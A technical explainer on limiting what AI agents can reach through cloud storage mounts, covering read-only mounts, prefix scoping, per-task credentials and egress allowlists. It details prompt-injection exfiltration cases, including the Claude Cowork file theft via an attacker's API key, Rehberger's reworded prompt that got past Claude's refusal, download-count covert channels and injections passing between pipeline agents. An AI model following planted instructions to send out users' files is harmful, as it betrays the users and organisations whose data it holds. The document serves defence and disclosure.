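# Least-privilege storage mounts for AI agents: read-only access, prefix scoping and per-task credentials against prompt-injected data theft

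## How storage mounts work and how prompt injection steals data

A storage mount makes files in cloud storage appear to a program as an ordinary directory. A least-privilege mount gives the program only the files its current task needs. Cloud providers built mounts for data analysis and machine learning, and operators now also use them to give documents to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools in a loop. Through a mount, an agent can list, search and read a company's files with standard shell commands.

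An attacker may have written some of the text an agent reads, and an agent that follows instructions in that text can pass on any file it can open. Operators can make the mount read-only, restrict it to one part of the storage, or issue a temporary credential for a single task. These measures act at different points between the shell command and the storage service, so this section starts with the path of a request.

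### Buckets, keys and prefixes

Object storage keeps whole files, called objects, in named containers called buckets and serves them through web requests. Amazon S3, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the best-known example; others include Google Cloud Storage and Cloudflare R2. Administrators usually grant access first at the bucket level. Each object's full name is a text string called its key, which is unique within the bucket.

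A bucket stores each object under a key, such as `photos/2006/January/sample.jpg`, which is a single string. The slashes are a naming convention, and the apparent folders are prefixes, the opening characters that a group of keys share. To show folders, software sends a list request with a delimiter, normally the slash, and the service groups keys that match up to that delimiter into one entry. *Organizing objects using prefixes*, from AWS, gives the example of a bucket that holds `sample.jpg` and four pictures whose keys start with `photos/`. The list request returns two entries, the file and the prefix `photos/`.

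The running example is an invented consultancy that keeps the documents of 200 clients in one bucket, under the prefixes `client-001/` to `client-200/`. Each prefix holds 150 files, for a total of 30,000 objects. An agent must summarise how client 42's contract terms changed, which requires 20 files, all under `client-042/`.

A list request with the slash as delimiter returns 200 entries for this bucket. Each entry is a prefix, a string that file names start with, though it looks like a separate folder. The prefix `client-04` is as valid as `client-042/`, and it matches ten clients and 1,500 files. If an administrator types the shorter form into an access rule, the agent can reach the files of nine extra clients, and its task still runs exactly as before.

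### From an open call to a signed request

Most programs that work on files cannot make storage requests, so a mount needs software to translate file operations into those requests. Linux systems usually do this with FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace), in which the kernel, the core of the operating system, passes file operations to an ordinary process called the filesystem daemon. AWS's FUSE program is Mountpoint for Amazon S3. When it launched in 2023, AWS's *The inside story on Mountpoint for Amazon S3* explained that many genomics and machine-learning tools expect local files, and that adapting them is laborious, or impossible for customers who do not own the source code. The same reasoning now applies to agents. Daytona, which provides sandboxes (isolated environments in which agents run code), advertises in *Mount External Storage* that existing tools, scripts and agents work on a mounted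 bucket without changes.

Suppose the consultancy has mounted its bucket at `/mnt/docs` and the agent runs `cat /mnt/docs/client-042/contract.txt`. The Linux man page *fuse(4)* describes the protocol the kernel follows in its side of the exchange.

1. The `cat` program makes an open call. The kernel recognises that the path lies inside a FUSE mount and sends the daemon lookup messages for the names in the path. The daemon replies with an identifier for the file and with attributes such as its size.
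2. The kernel sends an open message, whose flags show whether the program wants to read or write, and the daemon returns a handle. A read message follows, for a given number of bytes from a given position.
3. Mountpoint turns the path back into the key `client-042/contract.txt` and the read into a web request for that object. It signs the request with its credential. The signature authenticates the sender, and AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3* makes it a condition of every authenticated request.
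4. S3 gathers the policies that apply to the requester, the bucket and the object. If it finds no valid permission, it answers with the error "403 Forbidden", and an explicit denial by the bucket's owner also blocks the request, according to AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request*.
5. If S3 permits the request, the contents travel back through the daemon and the kernel to `cat`. If it refuses, the daemon can send the kernel an error number with no data, and `cat` fails as it would on a locked local file.

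A network file system such as Amazon S3 Files does more of this work on AWS's side, where it keeps a synchronised copy of the files in active use. The agent still gets the same kind of directory.

Each FUSE message carries the caller's user, group and process IDs, and the signature on the storage request identifies the holder of a credential. Neither records why the program is reading the file, so the kernel and S3 cannot distinguish a read that serves the user's task from one that serves an attacker.

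### Mount limits and credential limits

An operator can restrict access at the mount or at the credential. The mount determines what the directory shows. With the options in AWS's *Configuring and using Mountpoint*, the consultancy could mount only `client-042/`, so the other 199 clients' files would not appear, and add `ro` to make the mount read-only. The credential limits what the storage service permits, whichever program sends the request. By default, FUSE adds no access check of its own. The Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE* notes that the filesystem may apply its own access policy or leave access control to the underlying system.

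The two limits can differ widely, because Mountpoint doesn't change a bucket's permissions and uses whatever credential it finds on the machine. AWS's launch post describes shrinking a video on a machine with a mounted bucket. The first release of Mountpoint could not write, so the post directed readers to upload the new file with AWS's command-line program, after which it would appear in the mount. The bucket accepted the upload despite the read-only mount because the credential allowed writes.

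An agent with a shell can also bypass the mount if it can read the storage credential, and often it can. Daytona's examples for S3 and R2 pass the storage keys into the sandbox as environment variables, which the mount program reads. Other processes that inherit those variables can use the keys to send signed requests directly to the storage service. Limits set on a mount are much stronger when the mount software and its credential stay outside the sandbox and the agent gets only the mounted directory.

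Security therefore depends on the agent's reach, meaning all objects that a process working for the agent can read or change with any credential available to it, inside or outside the mount. For the consultancy, with a credential that the agent can use directly, the reach is as follows.

| The mount shows | The credential permits | Files in reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| whole bucket | whole bucket | 30,000 |
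| client 42 | whole bucket | 30,000 |
| client 42 | client 42 | 150 |
| the 20 task files | the 20 task files | 20 |

The second row is the easiest to misjudge, because an operator who sees 150 files in the directory may conclude that the agent can read only those files.

Cached copies also add to what an agent can reach. Mountpoint can keep a local cache, which holds object contents unencrypted on the machine while the bucket is mounted. It can also keep a shared cache of small objects in a second bucket. Any caller with access to that bucket can read the cached objects, and Mountpoint never deletes them itself. If the consultancy's agents all used one shared cache and could read it directly, an agent with a credential for client 42 might still find other clients' documents there. AWS advises customers to grant access to the cache bucket only to Mountpoint clients.

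### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a supplier of client 42 might send an invoice with a line in white type on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to copy every document it can find to a web address. Someone at the consultancy files the invoice under `client-042/`. Weeks later the agent opens it as one of its 20 files and reads the instruction, even though the attacker had no password and never accessed the bucket.

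Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* why it is hard even to define which instructions in documents a model should ignore. Users often want an agent to adjust its task to what it reads. An agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, may find that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarise both. A tool's documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. These cases differ from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Agents have no dependable record of where an instruction came from. Web browsers face a similar problem with scripts that pages load from elsewhere, but they record the address each script came from and confine the script with fixed rules.

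Training a model to resist injection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that blocks unauthorised access 99% of the time. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of the same malicious invoice may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 63% chance.

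Prompt injection can steal data only if the model follows the planted text, the agent can read data worth taking, and the agent has a way to send that data out, such as a web address that the sandbox may contact or a storage location that the attacker can read. If any of these conditions is missing, the attacker gets no data, although a hijacked agent with write access might still damage files.

### The expected loss

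A simple product puts the three conditions together:

expected loss = chance the injection works × chance a way out is open × value of what is readable

The second probability must be conditional on the injection having worked, since an attacker may choose the wording to suit a particular way of getting the data out. The product is also a pessimistic estimate because it includes everything a successful attacker could reach, but copying 30,000 files takes time and somebody may notice.

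As an example with invented numbers, suppose the injection works 2% of the time, the agent has a way to send data out in 25% of those cases, and each file is worth $100 to the consultancy. If the agent can read the whole bucket, the readable files are worth $3 million and the expected loss is $15,000 each time it meets a planted document. If it can read only client 42's files, they are worth $15,000 and the expected loss is $75. Cutting the number of readable files from 30,000 to 150 divides their total value, and therefore the expected loss, by 200.

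The other two factors are unchanged. The planted invoice is among the 20 files the agent must read, so the model is as likely to follow its instructions as before, and the network is just as open. To get the same gain from the first factor, the chance of a successful injection would have to fall from 2% to 0.01% against attackers who adapt. A prefix rule in a credential achieves that gain by comparing strings.

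The restriction cuts the expected loss by a factor of 200 only if every client's files are equally valuable, and they rarely are. If client 42 is in the middle of a secret merger and its documents account for half the value of the whole bucket, the same restriction only halves the expected loss. Somebody who can get a document into client 42's folder may well be after client 42 in particular, and limiting the agent to that client's files protects the other 199 clients but not the target. It does prevent a theft from one client from becoming a theft from all of them.

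### Least privilege

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error, and they gave the military "need-to-know" rule as an example. Their glossary defines "domain", a concept close to reach, as the set of objects that a principal (a user or program with its own permissions) can currently access directly. It defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that the program cannot release them. Least privilege shrinks the third factor in the loss product, and confinement shrinks the second.

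Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. For this reason, it is usually better to set a limit in the credential than in the mount. A check in the mount covers only requests that pass through the mount, whereas S3 evaluates its policies on every request it receives.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer system was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. A hijacked agent fits this description because its credential is valid and its process is the one the operator started, but its instructions have changed. A reviewer can read a conventional program's code to get some idea of how it will use its permissions, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on text from strangers. It is therefore sensible to assume that any permission the agent holds may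 at some point be used for someone else's purposes. In their collection of real attacks, Christodorescu and colleagues list violations of least privilege in the cases involving Microsoft's assistant Copilot, the code editor Cursor, and the coding agent Devin, which leaked secrets.

It is hard to know the smallest set of permissions an agent needs. A phone app does a fixed range of things, so its developer can set its permissions in advance, but an agent's needs depend on what its user has just asked for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on GitLab issue 745, for which the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. Working out the new permissions with an empty context is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If it keeps the old context,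 the new permissions may be based on text that an attacker wrote.

The consultancy has a milder form of the same problem. When the task starts, the operator knows that it concerns client 42, but possibly nobody knows which 20 of the 150 files matter, since finding them is part of the agent's job. The operator can easily limit access to the client's prefix, but this leaves 130 unneeded files in reach. Limiting access to exactly the 20 needed files requires a trustworthy way to choose them before the agent has read any.

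## Amazon S3 Files: how a file view of a bucket widens an agent's reach

When nobody knows in advance which few files a task needs, it is easiest to let the agent search the whole bucket. Amazon S3 Files, which AWS launched in April 2026, makes this quick to set up. AWS's *Launching S3 Files, making S3 buckets accessible as file systems* demonstrates how to enter a bucket's name in a web form, mount the entire bucket as a file system on a virtual machine and work in it with ordinary commands.

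S3 Files lets clients access a bucket or prefix through Elastic File System, Amazon's existing network file system. It supports up to 25,000 active connections, according to AWS's product page, *Amazon S3 Files*, and clients can read, edit and delete files. S3 Files waits 60 seconds after a program stops writing to a file, then copies it to the bucket as a new version of the object. According to AWS's *Understanding how synchronization works*, deleting a file adds a delete marker in the bucket, so the earlier versions remain.

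### Why AWS offers files to agents

According to *S3 Files and the changing face of S3* (Warfield, 2026), coding agents readily turn to Unix tools that work on local files. When the data is in S3, they must also work out how to list the objects, download them and work on the copies. Andy Warfield, an AWS vice-president, gave VentureBeat the example of log analysis. Before the mount existed, a developer using a coding agent such as Claude Code had to say where in S3 the logs were and tell the agent to download them. In a long session the agent would compact its context, replacing older material with a shorter version, and often lose track of what it had downloaded. Warfield would then remind it that the data was already there. With a mount, the developer gives a path and the agent starts reading. Warfield describes a big acceleration but gives no figures.

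Under the old procedure, the agent's disk held only the logs that somebody had told it to fetch, although nobody intended this as a security measure. A mounted bucket also contains whatever else is stored alongside those logs.

### One search or 30,000 calls

Suppose the consultancy gives its agent a storage tool, a function that takes a bucket name and a key and returns one object. The contract task takes 20 reads. To read every client's documents, a hijacked agent would have to make 30,000 calls and pass each file through the model's context, a total of 60 million tokens (word fragments) at an invented average of 2,000 per file. This inefficiency gives the other clients some protection.

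With the whole bucket mounted at `/mnt/docs`, the agent can run `grep -ril merger /mnt/docs`. The command searches all 30,000 files but prints only the names of matching files, so only a dozen lines may reach the model. The agent can then pack those files into an archive without reading them. AWS's *Performance specifications* gives a rate of up to 2,400 objects a second for importing changes from a bucket. If first reads go at a similar pace, S3 Files could bring in the consultancy's whole bucket in about 13 seconds.

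How much the mount widens an agent's reach depends on the tool it is compared with. An agent that has a shell, AWS's command-line program and a credential for the bucket can already copy everything with one recursive command, so the mount saves it a step and some disk space but gives an attacker little. The difference is large only when the mount replaces a tool that returns one named object at a time.

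### When the mount adds permissions

Mounting a bucket adds nothing to an agent's reach if the agent's process already holds a credential for the whole bucket, but with S3 Files the credential behind the mount is usually not the agent's own. AWS's *Prerequisites for S3 Files* describes two roles, which are identities with permissions that a service or machine can take on. S3 Files uses one to read, write and delete objects in the bucket. The machine that mounts the file system uses the other to connect and to read objects directly from S3. The direct route is for speed, and S3 Files uses it for reads of 1 MiB or more and for data it has not copied to its own storage.

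According to AWS's *POSIX permissions in S3 Files*, AWS's access policies control direct requests to S3, while S3 Files applies Unix file permissions, which specify who on the machine may read or write each file, to files opened through the mount. If the consultancy narrows the machine's S3 permission to `client-042/` but mounts a file system that covers the whole bucket, the agent should still be able to open other clients' small files through the mount, because S3 Files fetches them with its own role.

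An operator could just as easily make the opposite mistake by mounting only client 42's directory but using AWS's sample policy for the machine's role unchanged. That policy permits direct reads of every object in the bucket. AWS says operators can add a prefix to it, but the mount works with or without one.

A mount also lets more programs read the files. By default, every user on the machine can read objects that were not written to the bucket through the mount. A document converter or a newly installed package can therefore open the consultancy's contracts without a storage credential or any S3 code. With the storage tool, only the process that holds the credential can fetch them. The difference is smaller on machines where any program can obtain the machine's own credential, though a malicious package would still need code to access cloud storage.

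Operators also lose a chance to check each request. Every call to the storage tool passes through their code and includes the object key, so the code can check the key against the task's client, ask a person for approval or stop after 100 files. With a mount, the same code receives a shell command, and a short script can open thousands of paths that do not appear in that command.

S3 evaluates its policies on every request, whereas S3 Files checks the right to connect when a machine mounts the file system and then relies on Unix permissions for individual files. Warfield explains that access policies take much more work to evaluate than file permissions, and that file systems often check once and then use a handle for later access. This design is sensible for performance, but it falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

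### What AWS records about each read

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records when a file system is created or mounted, but AWS's *Logging with CloudTrail for S3 Files* states that S3 Files does not log file reads or writes. The consultancy could establish that the agent's machine mounted the bucket at 9:02, but not whether the agent then opened 20 files or 30,000.

A storage tool can leave a much better record than a mount. According to Drata, a compliance software company, CloudTrail can log operations on individual S3 objects, including GetObject, the request that fetches an object. AWS's *Logging data events* notes that CloudTrail doesn't log these events by default and charges extra for them, so the operator has to turn the logging on. Many buckets accessed through storage tools may therefore have no better records than those accessed through a mount.

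Object-level logging should capture mounted reads that go directly to the bucket, because they are S3 requests. Reads of small files are harder to trace because when a program first opens a directory, S3 Files imports the data of every file in it below 128 KiB. The bucket's log would presumably show 150 imports for `client-042/` whether the agent opened 20 of those files or all of them.

Operators also get usage metrics, including the number of bytes read. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing S3 Files* says these normally arrive at one-minute intervals, so a 13-second sweep could show up as one high reading with no file names. The mount software does write object keys to a log on the machine. AWS's *S3 Files best practices* suggests restricting access to that log because the names may be sensitive. A hijacked agent running as root could read or erase it.

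### Five agents on one mount

AWS also promotes S3 Files as a way for agents to pass work to each other. *Orchestrating multi-agent AI architectures with Amazon S3 Files* provides code for a pipeline that processes customer forms at a financial firm. Each agent runs on a different AWS computing service, and all use the same file system.

| Agent | Runs on | Reads from | Writes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
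| Intake | EC2, a virtual machine | `customer-forms/` | `intake/` |
| Risk | Lambda, a short-lived function | `intake/` | `analyzed/` |
| Compliance | EKS, a Kubernetes cluster | `analyzed/` | `validated/` |
| Report | ECS on Fargate, a container | `validated/` | `reports/` and `documents/` |
| Summary | AgentCore Runtime, a managed service for agents | `reports/` | `summaries/` |

According to AWS, the agents differ only in their system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and their directories. The directories are separated only by convention. The intake and compliance machines mount the file system directly as root. The other three agents connect as one shared user, and the setup lets every user read, write and delete in the pipeline directories. If the risk agent's program opened `validated/` instead of `intake/`, the file system would allow it.

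An instruction that a customer plants in a form first reaches the intake model. In the published code, that model has no tools, so it cannot open files. A Python program reads one form, puts its content into a prompt and saves the model's answer. The injected instruction can therefore use only what is in the model's context. The program reuses one agent object for every form, so the pipeline depends on the agent being stateless between calls, as AWS describes it. If the agent kept its conversation, earlier customers' forms would be in context alongside the planted one.

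The intake program itself can read every customer's form and every later agent's output. If a developer gave the model a shell, the model could use all of that access to follow the injected instruction. This would be an ordinary change, since AWS's product page recommends S3 Files for agents that depend on command-line tools and shell scripts.

With a shell, the hijacked intake agent could also forge the work of the other agents. The risk program skips any form that already has an output file, so the intake agent could save its own favourable analysis in `analyzed/` before the risk program runs. The compliance agent would then read the forgery as a genuine analysis.

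### How an injection passes to the next agent

An injection can move through the published pipeline even without a shell. The intake program copies the form's `document_type` field into the file it writes without showing it to the intake model. The risk and compliance programs each insert the field into the opening words of their prompts and copy it into their output. The report program leaves the field out of its prompt but copies it into the finished report, and the summary program puts the complete reports into its prompt. If customers can type freely in that field, a planted sentence reaches the risk, compliance and summary models word for word, without any model having to reproduce it.

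Text planted in the body of the form has a harder time reaching later models, because the intake model has to repeat it in its answer, perhaps in the summary that its instructions request. The program checks only that the answer is valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data, so a malicious sentence inside a JSON field passes. Each later program pastes the previous model's answer into its own prompt, so the text keeps moving to the next model as long as each one repeats it.

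The summary agent is the most valuable target, because its program puts all the reports into a single prompt. If an injected instruction reached that prompt, the model might copy one customer's details into the summary that everyone reads. A person or another program would still have to send the summary to the attacker, because the model has no tools and AgentCore has no internet access by default in the pipeline's private network. An attacker might more easily get a false "PASS" from the compliance agent, which doesn't require stealing data. AWS reports no tests with hostile forms, so it is unclear how often these models would follow or repeat such text.

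A scanner that inspects new objects in the bucket would probably come too late. Other agents can read a file as soon as the writer closes it, and the compliance program looks for new files every ten seconds, but the object doesn't reach the bucket until about a minute after the file is closed. According to AWS, writes through the mount also don't trigger S3's event notifications, so a scanner that waits for those notifications would not start.

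Shared files can also carry an injection into later tasks. Warfield told VentureBeat that AWS's teams have agents leave investigation notes and task summaries in shared project directories. In May 2026, AWS added S3 Files mounts to AgentCore. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026) suggests using them for skills (reusable instructions for agents), tool libraries and knowledge bases. Sessions and agents share these mounts, whereas AgentCore's session storage is isolated for each session, as AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* explains. If a hijacked session can edit a shared skill, later sessions may load the attacker's text as guidance from their operator, even after somebody deletes the original malicious document.

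### The limits AWS provides

S3 Files has several controls that could confine these agents, and the published pipeline uses few of them.

| Control | What it can limit | In AWS's pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File system on a prefix | The part of the bucket in the mount | No prefix specified |
| Access point | The top directory and the user identity | Three agents share one; two use none |
| File system policy | Which roles can mount, write or act as root, and through which access point | Required for access; no separate rules for each agent shown |
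| Read-only access | Writes through the mount | Not used; every agent can write |

The consultancy's simplest choice is to create a file system on `client-042/` alone. AWS recommends this kind of prefix limit as part of least privilege. The machine's direct permission to read from S3 needs the same limit.

An access point is a named entrance to a file system that can confine a client to one directory and assign it a fixed user identity. According to AWS's *Creating access points for an S3 file system*, its default root directory is the root of the whole file system. An access point also doesn't restrict which roles can use it. AWS's *Control client access to an S3 Files file system* warns that, without a file system policy, any role with permission to mount can use any access point. An agent meant to use client 42's access point could then mount client 43's. AWS's remedy is two rules for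 each role, one allowing the intended access point and one denying all others.

This remedy does not scale to 200 clients on one file system. AWS's *How S3 Files works with IAM* gives a limit of 20,000 characters for a file system policy, or 100 per client, which is about the length of one access point's full identifier. The consultancy would do better to create separate file systems for its clients.

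The policy in AWS's *Creating file system policies* lets a role mount the file system but does not grant write permission. This does not guarantee read-only access, because an allow rule in either the file system policy or the role's own policy is enough to permit writing. If the role's own policy allows writes, only an explicit deny rule reliably blocks them.

AWS justifies the pipeline's shared access point by saying that all the agents work on the same data, and suggests separate access points as security requirements grow. That reasoning suits five trusted programs better than five models that read text from customers. If the computing service allows two mounts, the risk agent could have a read-only access point for `intake/` and a writable one for `analyzed/`. With similar limits on the other agents, a hijacked intake agent could no longer forge an analysis or read the finished reports.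 The risk agent would still have to read what the intake agent wrote, including any instructions the customer had planted there.

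## Claude Cowork: files stolen through an allowed domain

AWS published no attacks on its pipeline, but researchers have carried out a complete theft, from planted text to stolen file, against Claude Cowork, another agent that works in a mounted directory. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview for everyday office work on 12 January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an outsider could obtain a user's documents through it. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, staged the attack in these steps.

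1. The user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploaded a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. It looked like a skill for analysing property, but it also held instructions in white one-point type on a white background.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, so Claude opened the document and read the hidden text.
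4. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the largest file it could find to Anthropic's own file storage. It used an API key (a password for programs) from the hidden text. The key belonged to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the file went there.
5. The attacker opened the file and could question Claude about it. It contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

Cowork never prompted the user for approval. It ran Claude's commands in a virtual machine that could contact very few outside addresses. The list of permitted addresses, called an egress allowlist, included api.anthropic.com, which programs use to access Anthropic's models and file storage. The allowlist permitted the upload because it went to that address.

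The folder was on the user's computer, not in a bucket. Cowork mounted it into the virtual machine, where Claude could read it with ordinary commands, just as an agent reads a bucket through Mountpoint. If the folder had been a mounted bucket, opening the file would also have sent S3 a validly signed request, and the upload would have been identical. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack as able to take any file the agent can see.

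PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. In that test, a developer building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude sent customer records to the attacker's account. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, so the tests show that the attack could work but not how often it would.

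### An earlier warning and a later fix

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same route in Anthropic's chat product, Claude.ai, and described it in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The default network setting for code that Claude ran there, "Package managers only", allowed connections to api.anthropic.com as well as to sites for downloading software. Rehberger planted instructions in a document, and Claude followed them, saving the user's latest conversation to a file and uploading it with Rehberger's API key. Each upload could hold 30 MB, and an attacker could make several. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because the API key was visible, until Rehberger reworked the text.

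He reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later it confirmed that flaws of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. The upload route still worked when Cowork launched in January. In March, the security company Oasis chained it with two other flaws in Claude.ai to steal information from a user's past conversations. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reported that Anthropic had patched the flaw that delivered the hidden prompt and was still working on the other two, including the upload route.

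Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic's fix for Cowork does roughly this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarised Anthropic's description in July.

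Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. An attacker's upload looks like a customer storing a file in their own account. The disadvantage is that the check now runs on the same machine as the agent's code, so it would presumably fail if that code gained control of the whole machine.

The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the network egress controls entirely. A web address can contain stolen text, so an operator who checks only the allowlist may miss an easier way for data to leave. In deployments that run Claude through another provider, Anthropic also adds api.anthropic.com to the agent's allowlist automatically if the operator leaves usage analytics on.

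### Which limits would have helped

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. Read-only access would not have prevented the theft, because Claude only had to read the loan estimate and send it elsewhere. Rehberger's version of the attack saved a file before uploading it, but it wrote that file to the sandbox's own disk rather than the mounted folder. Read-only access would have helped only if the attacker had also tried to alter the user's documents.

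A narrower folder would have reduced the loss, although no choice of folder protects a document that the task needs. If the consultancy's files average 200 KB (another invented figure), client 42's 150 files come to 30 MB and fit in one upload of the size Rehberger reports. The whole bucket comes to 6 GB and would take 200 uploads. Somebody might notice that many, but an attacker who completed a tenth of them would still have the equivalent of 20 clients' files.

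Anthropic advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files, such as financial documents, and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought it unfair to ask non-programmers to recognise signs of prompt injection. PromptArmor added that Anthropic was encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, where sensitive files tend to be. Approval prompts might not have done much better, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its requests.

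Cowork also kept the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. This is good practice, but it did not stop the upload, because the attacker's key arrived inside the document. A per-task credential for a bucket would have the same limitation: it restricts which files the agent can fetch, but a hijacked agent can still upload those files with the attacker's credential.

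The allowlist failed because it checked only the destination, and anyone can have an account with the service there. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as granting a capability, since allowing a domain also allows every function available through it. For api.anthropic.com, those functions included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

An allowed service can leak data even if it doesn't accept uploads. Claude Code's web fetch tool was pre-approved to fetch any page on huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that a hijacked agent could request files from an attacker's own repositories there. The site counts these requests as downloads, so the attacker could read a message from the pattern of counts. Each request carries very little data, so this method is probably better suited to stealing a password than a folder of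 contracts. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and GitLab's advisory database credits Novee, a security company, with reporting it.

### An attacker's bucket at an allowed provider

Storage providers have the same weakness as Anthropic's file service. Suppose the consultancy runs its agent in a private network on AWS and lets it contact only S3, which also hosts every other customer's buckets. The network can connect to S3 through a VPC endpoint, which is a private connection to an AWS service. Cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?* warns that an S3 endpoint allows access to any bucket by default.

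A hijacked agent could copy client 42's files to an attacker's bucket with either of two credentials. If the agent used the consultancy's credential, the attacker would first set a bucket policy that accepts uploads from the consultancy's identity. The upload would then succeed if the credential allowed writing to any bucket. A credential that permits only reads under `client-042/` would block the upload.

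If the hijacked agent used a credential from the planted text, as in the Cowork attack, S3 would receive a request from one of its customers to store a file in that customer's own bucket. The consultancy's permissions, however narrow, would not apply.

AWS's remedy is to restrict access by who owns the bucket. The condition `s3:ResourceAccount` compares the owner's account number with an approved one, and `aws:ResourceOrgID` does the same for a whole organisation. AWS notes that administrators then don't have to list every permitted bucket by name. In *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters*, AWS calls these rules a "resource perimeter". Their effect depends on where the administrator attaches them.

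| Rule | Upload with the agent's credential | Upload with the attacker's credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credential limited to reading `client-042/` | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Organisation-wide policy that requires company-owned buckets | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Endpoint policy that requires company-owned buckets | Blocked at the endpoint | Blocked at the endpoint |

The organisation-wide policy, which AWS calls a service control policy, sets the maximum permissions of the company's own identities. It does not apply to an attacker's identity from outside the organisation. An endpoint policy applies to every request made through the network connection, whoever signs it. Like a service control policy, it limits access but does not grant it. AWS's example also requires the requester to belong to the organisation, which adds a second check against outside credentials.

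AWS points out that an endpoint policy applies only to requests that pass through the endpoint. If the consultancy's sandbox can also reach S3 over the public internet, a hijacked agent can use that route to bypass the policy. A sandbox rented from another company usually runs outside the customer's network, where the customer's endpoint policy doesn't protect it. In that case, the sandbox needs either a proxy that checks which bucket each request is for or no direct connection to the storage provider. It can work without a direct connection if the mount software runs outside the sandbox.

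Some legitimate work requires access to buckets a company doesn't own. Amazon SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, keeps ready-made models in its own buckets, and a business partner may ask the company to deliver files to the partner's bucket. Administrators can add exceptions, but identifying a bucket only by name is unsafe because a partner might delete it and a stranger might create a new one with the same name. AWS's sample policy therefore also checks the partner's account number.

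A rule about ownership doesn't stop an agent from copying files to a company-owned bucket that the public can read. Files can leak through any store that the agent can write to and an attacker can read, whoever owns it.

### Ordinary output as a way out

An agent that can't contact any outside address still has to deliver its work, and an attacker may be among the people who read it. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee, tested this with coding agents that reply to bug reports and proposed code changes in public threads. An outsider submits a proposed change with a tidy description that contains commands. The agent reads the description, gets approval to run the commands, and posts their output in the thread, where the outsider can read it.

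Meged ran the attack against three vendors' own code repositories, using the vendors' default configurations, and Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Anthropic patched the flaws and paid Meged over several rounds, but he learned from each patch where to look next. By the final round he was recovering secrets with no outbound connection to an attacker, no write and no log entry. An egress allowlist can't block such an attack, because the company's own software publishes the data.

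Meged attributes the problem to combining decisions that can each be reasonable alone. The software approves a command because it only reads, then publishes the output by default. An operator may make the same mistake with a read-only mount by treating every command in it as harmless, even though the results go to a public page. Meged recommends checking again when a later stage uses or publishes the output.

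Other disclosures suggest that the problem extends beyond one product. Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and Google's advisory carries the maximum severity score of 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, one stage of a workflow could leave material in a shared workspace that the next stage treated as trusted, much as the agents in AWS's form-processing pipeline trust each other's files. Novee presented the work in August, and *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported that one untrusted bug report could be enough to start an attack.

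An agent can also reach secrets outside the folder that an operator meant to expose. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically on code repositories, removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but not from the files its file-reading tool could open. The tool could read the workflow's Anthropic API key, and potentially other credentials, from a system file. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128.

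Private messages can also leak data. Willison (2026) describes a Microsoft case in which an agent's messages could contain images from external websites. When a user opened a message, the request for the image could send data to the attacker. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a further login, so one leaked link could have given the attacker a whole file.

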